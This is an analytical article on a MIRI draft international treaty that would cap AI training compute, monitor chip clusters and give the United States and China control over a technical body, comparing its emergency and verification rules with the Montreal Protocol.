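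The method would also become less useful if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, if it took the same time. They are unsure that anyone could find a site that small. This is one reason they would restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself.

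### A draft agreement and its technical body

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, the institute fears that companies will build AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to make it safe. The draft would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing ones.

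The draft treaty would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This chip limit supports the limits on training runs, because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24.

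The technical panel would be the Coalition Technical Body, which would have more power than a purely advisory panel. It could demand tests of models trained within the limits to check whether those limits were still low enough. It would also receive inspection results, governments' intelligence and whistleblowers' reports. The governing body would be an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years, could recall them, and could admit other countries as members.

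If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, the size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it.

| | Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | Emergency change under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 6 months before the meeting | None |
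| Start | Normally 6 months after notification | Immediate |
| Duration | Until the parties change it | 30 days without the council's approval |
| Who can block it | More than a third of the parties voting, or half of either group | The United States or China |
| Who has to comply | All parties | All parties |

Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations, half the permitted maximum, and finds that it can plan a cyberattack on a power grid without help. The Director-General lowers the maximum to 3 × 10^23 that day. If the United States approves the change but China has not by day 30, the maximum returns to 10^24, even if nobody has found a mistake in the test. Under the ozone treaty's timetable, the lower limit would normally take at least a year to take effect but would then stay in force.

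The default is much stricter for individual training runs. A run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors before it could start, and the technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Computing is a substitute that inspectors can count, but the limit on it needs regular revision. If research continued as before, with the threefold gain they estimate each year, the maximum would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year just to keep out models of the same capability.

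An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also ban training above a certain amount of computing. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, which makes the treaty easier to sign. But governments would still have to settle who reviews new evidence and who can change the cap, the questions they are most likely to disagree on.

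### Whether the major powers would agree

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. Their argument doesn't address the case of a government that thinks the chance is far below 10%, or that believes its rival would cheat. The United States has already objected to the UN's AI panel, even though the panel has no power over any company.

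They also suggest starting with smaller steps. The two countries could first promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals. Later they could notify each other before large training runs and test ways of checking how chips are used. The ozone treaty also developed gradually. The original 1987 text only reduced CFC production, and later decisions ended it. But CFC makers could sell substitutes, whereas an AI company under the draft would have to give up developing its main product.

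#### Verification

A country might hide chips or run a small secret project. Scher and colleagues reply that large projects need thousands of specialised chips and skilled people, and that whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum, could expose many smaller ones. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow much of their work. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect if they found a different way to build AI.

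The draft also allows inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council must agree to an inspection, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence. The scientists who traced CFC-11 faced no such veto. The draft would be stronger if a country under suspicion had no vote on whether inspectors could enter.

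If other measures failed, the draft would permit countries to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort. Scher and colleagues think this threat would deter cheating. The standard of evidence therefore matters far more than in the ozone treaty, because acting on a false alarm could start a war. The draft requires "credible evidence", but the technical body need not confirm it before an attack. The council would review the attack, but not necessarily beforehand.

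#### Control by the two largest powers

The technical body would depend on the governments it was meant to check. The United States and China could remove its head, veto its decisions and change the agreement without any other country's consent. The other parties could only recommend changes. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and keeps decisions fast by involving few governments. They also argue that requiring both countries to agree protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

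That is true of the permanent limits, but the same rule lets either country end an emergency limit by doing nothing. The draft could instead keep an emergency limit in force until both countries agreed to lift it. That would protect the public better while the evidence was under review. But it would also let an official restrict a superpower's industry indefinitely with only one other government's support, which would make both countries less likely to join.

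Critics might also fear that governments would use the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede the risk and suggest narrow powers, transparency and international oversight. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement as few as one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. That argument is persuasive only to people who expect such a system soon and think its makers could control it. The safeguards matter more to everyone else, and the draft leaves most of their details for later.
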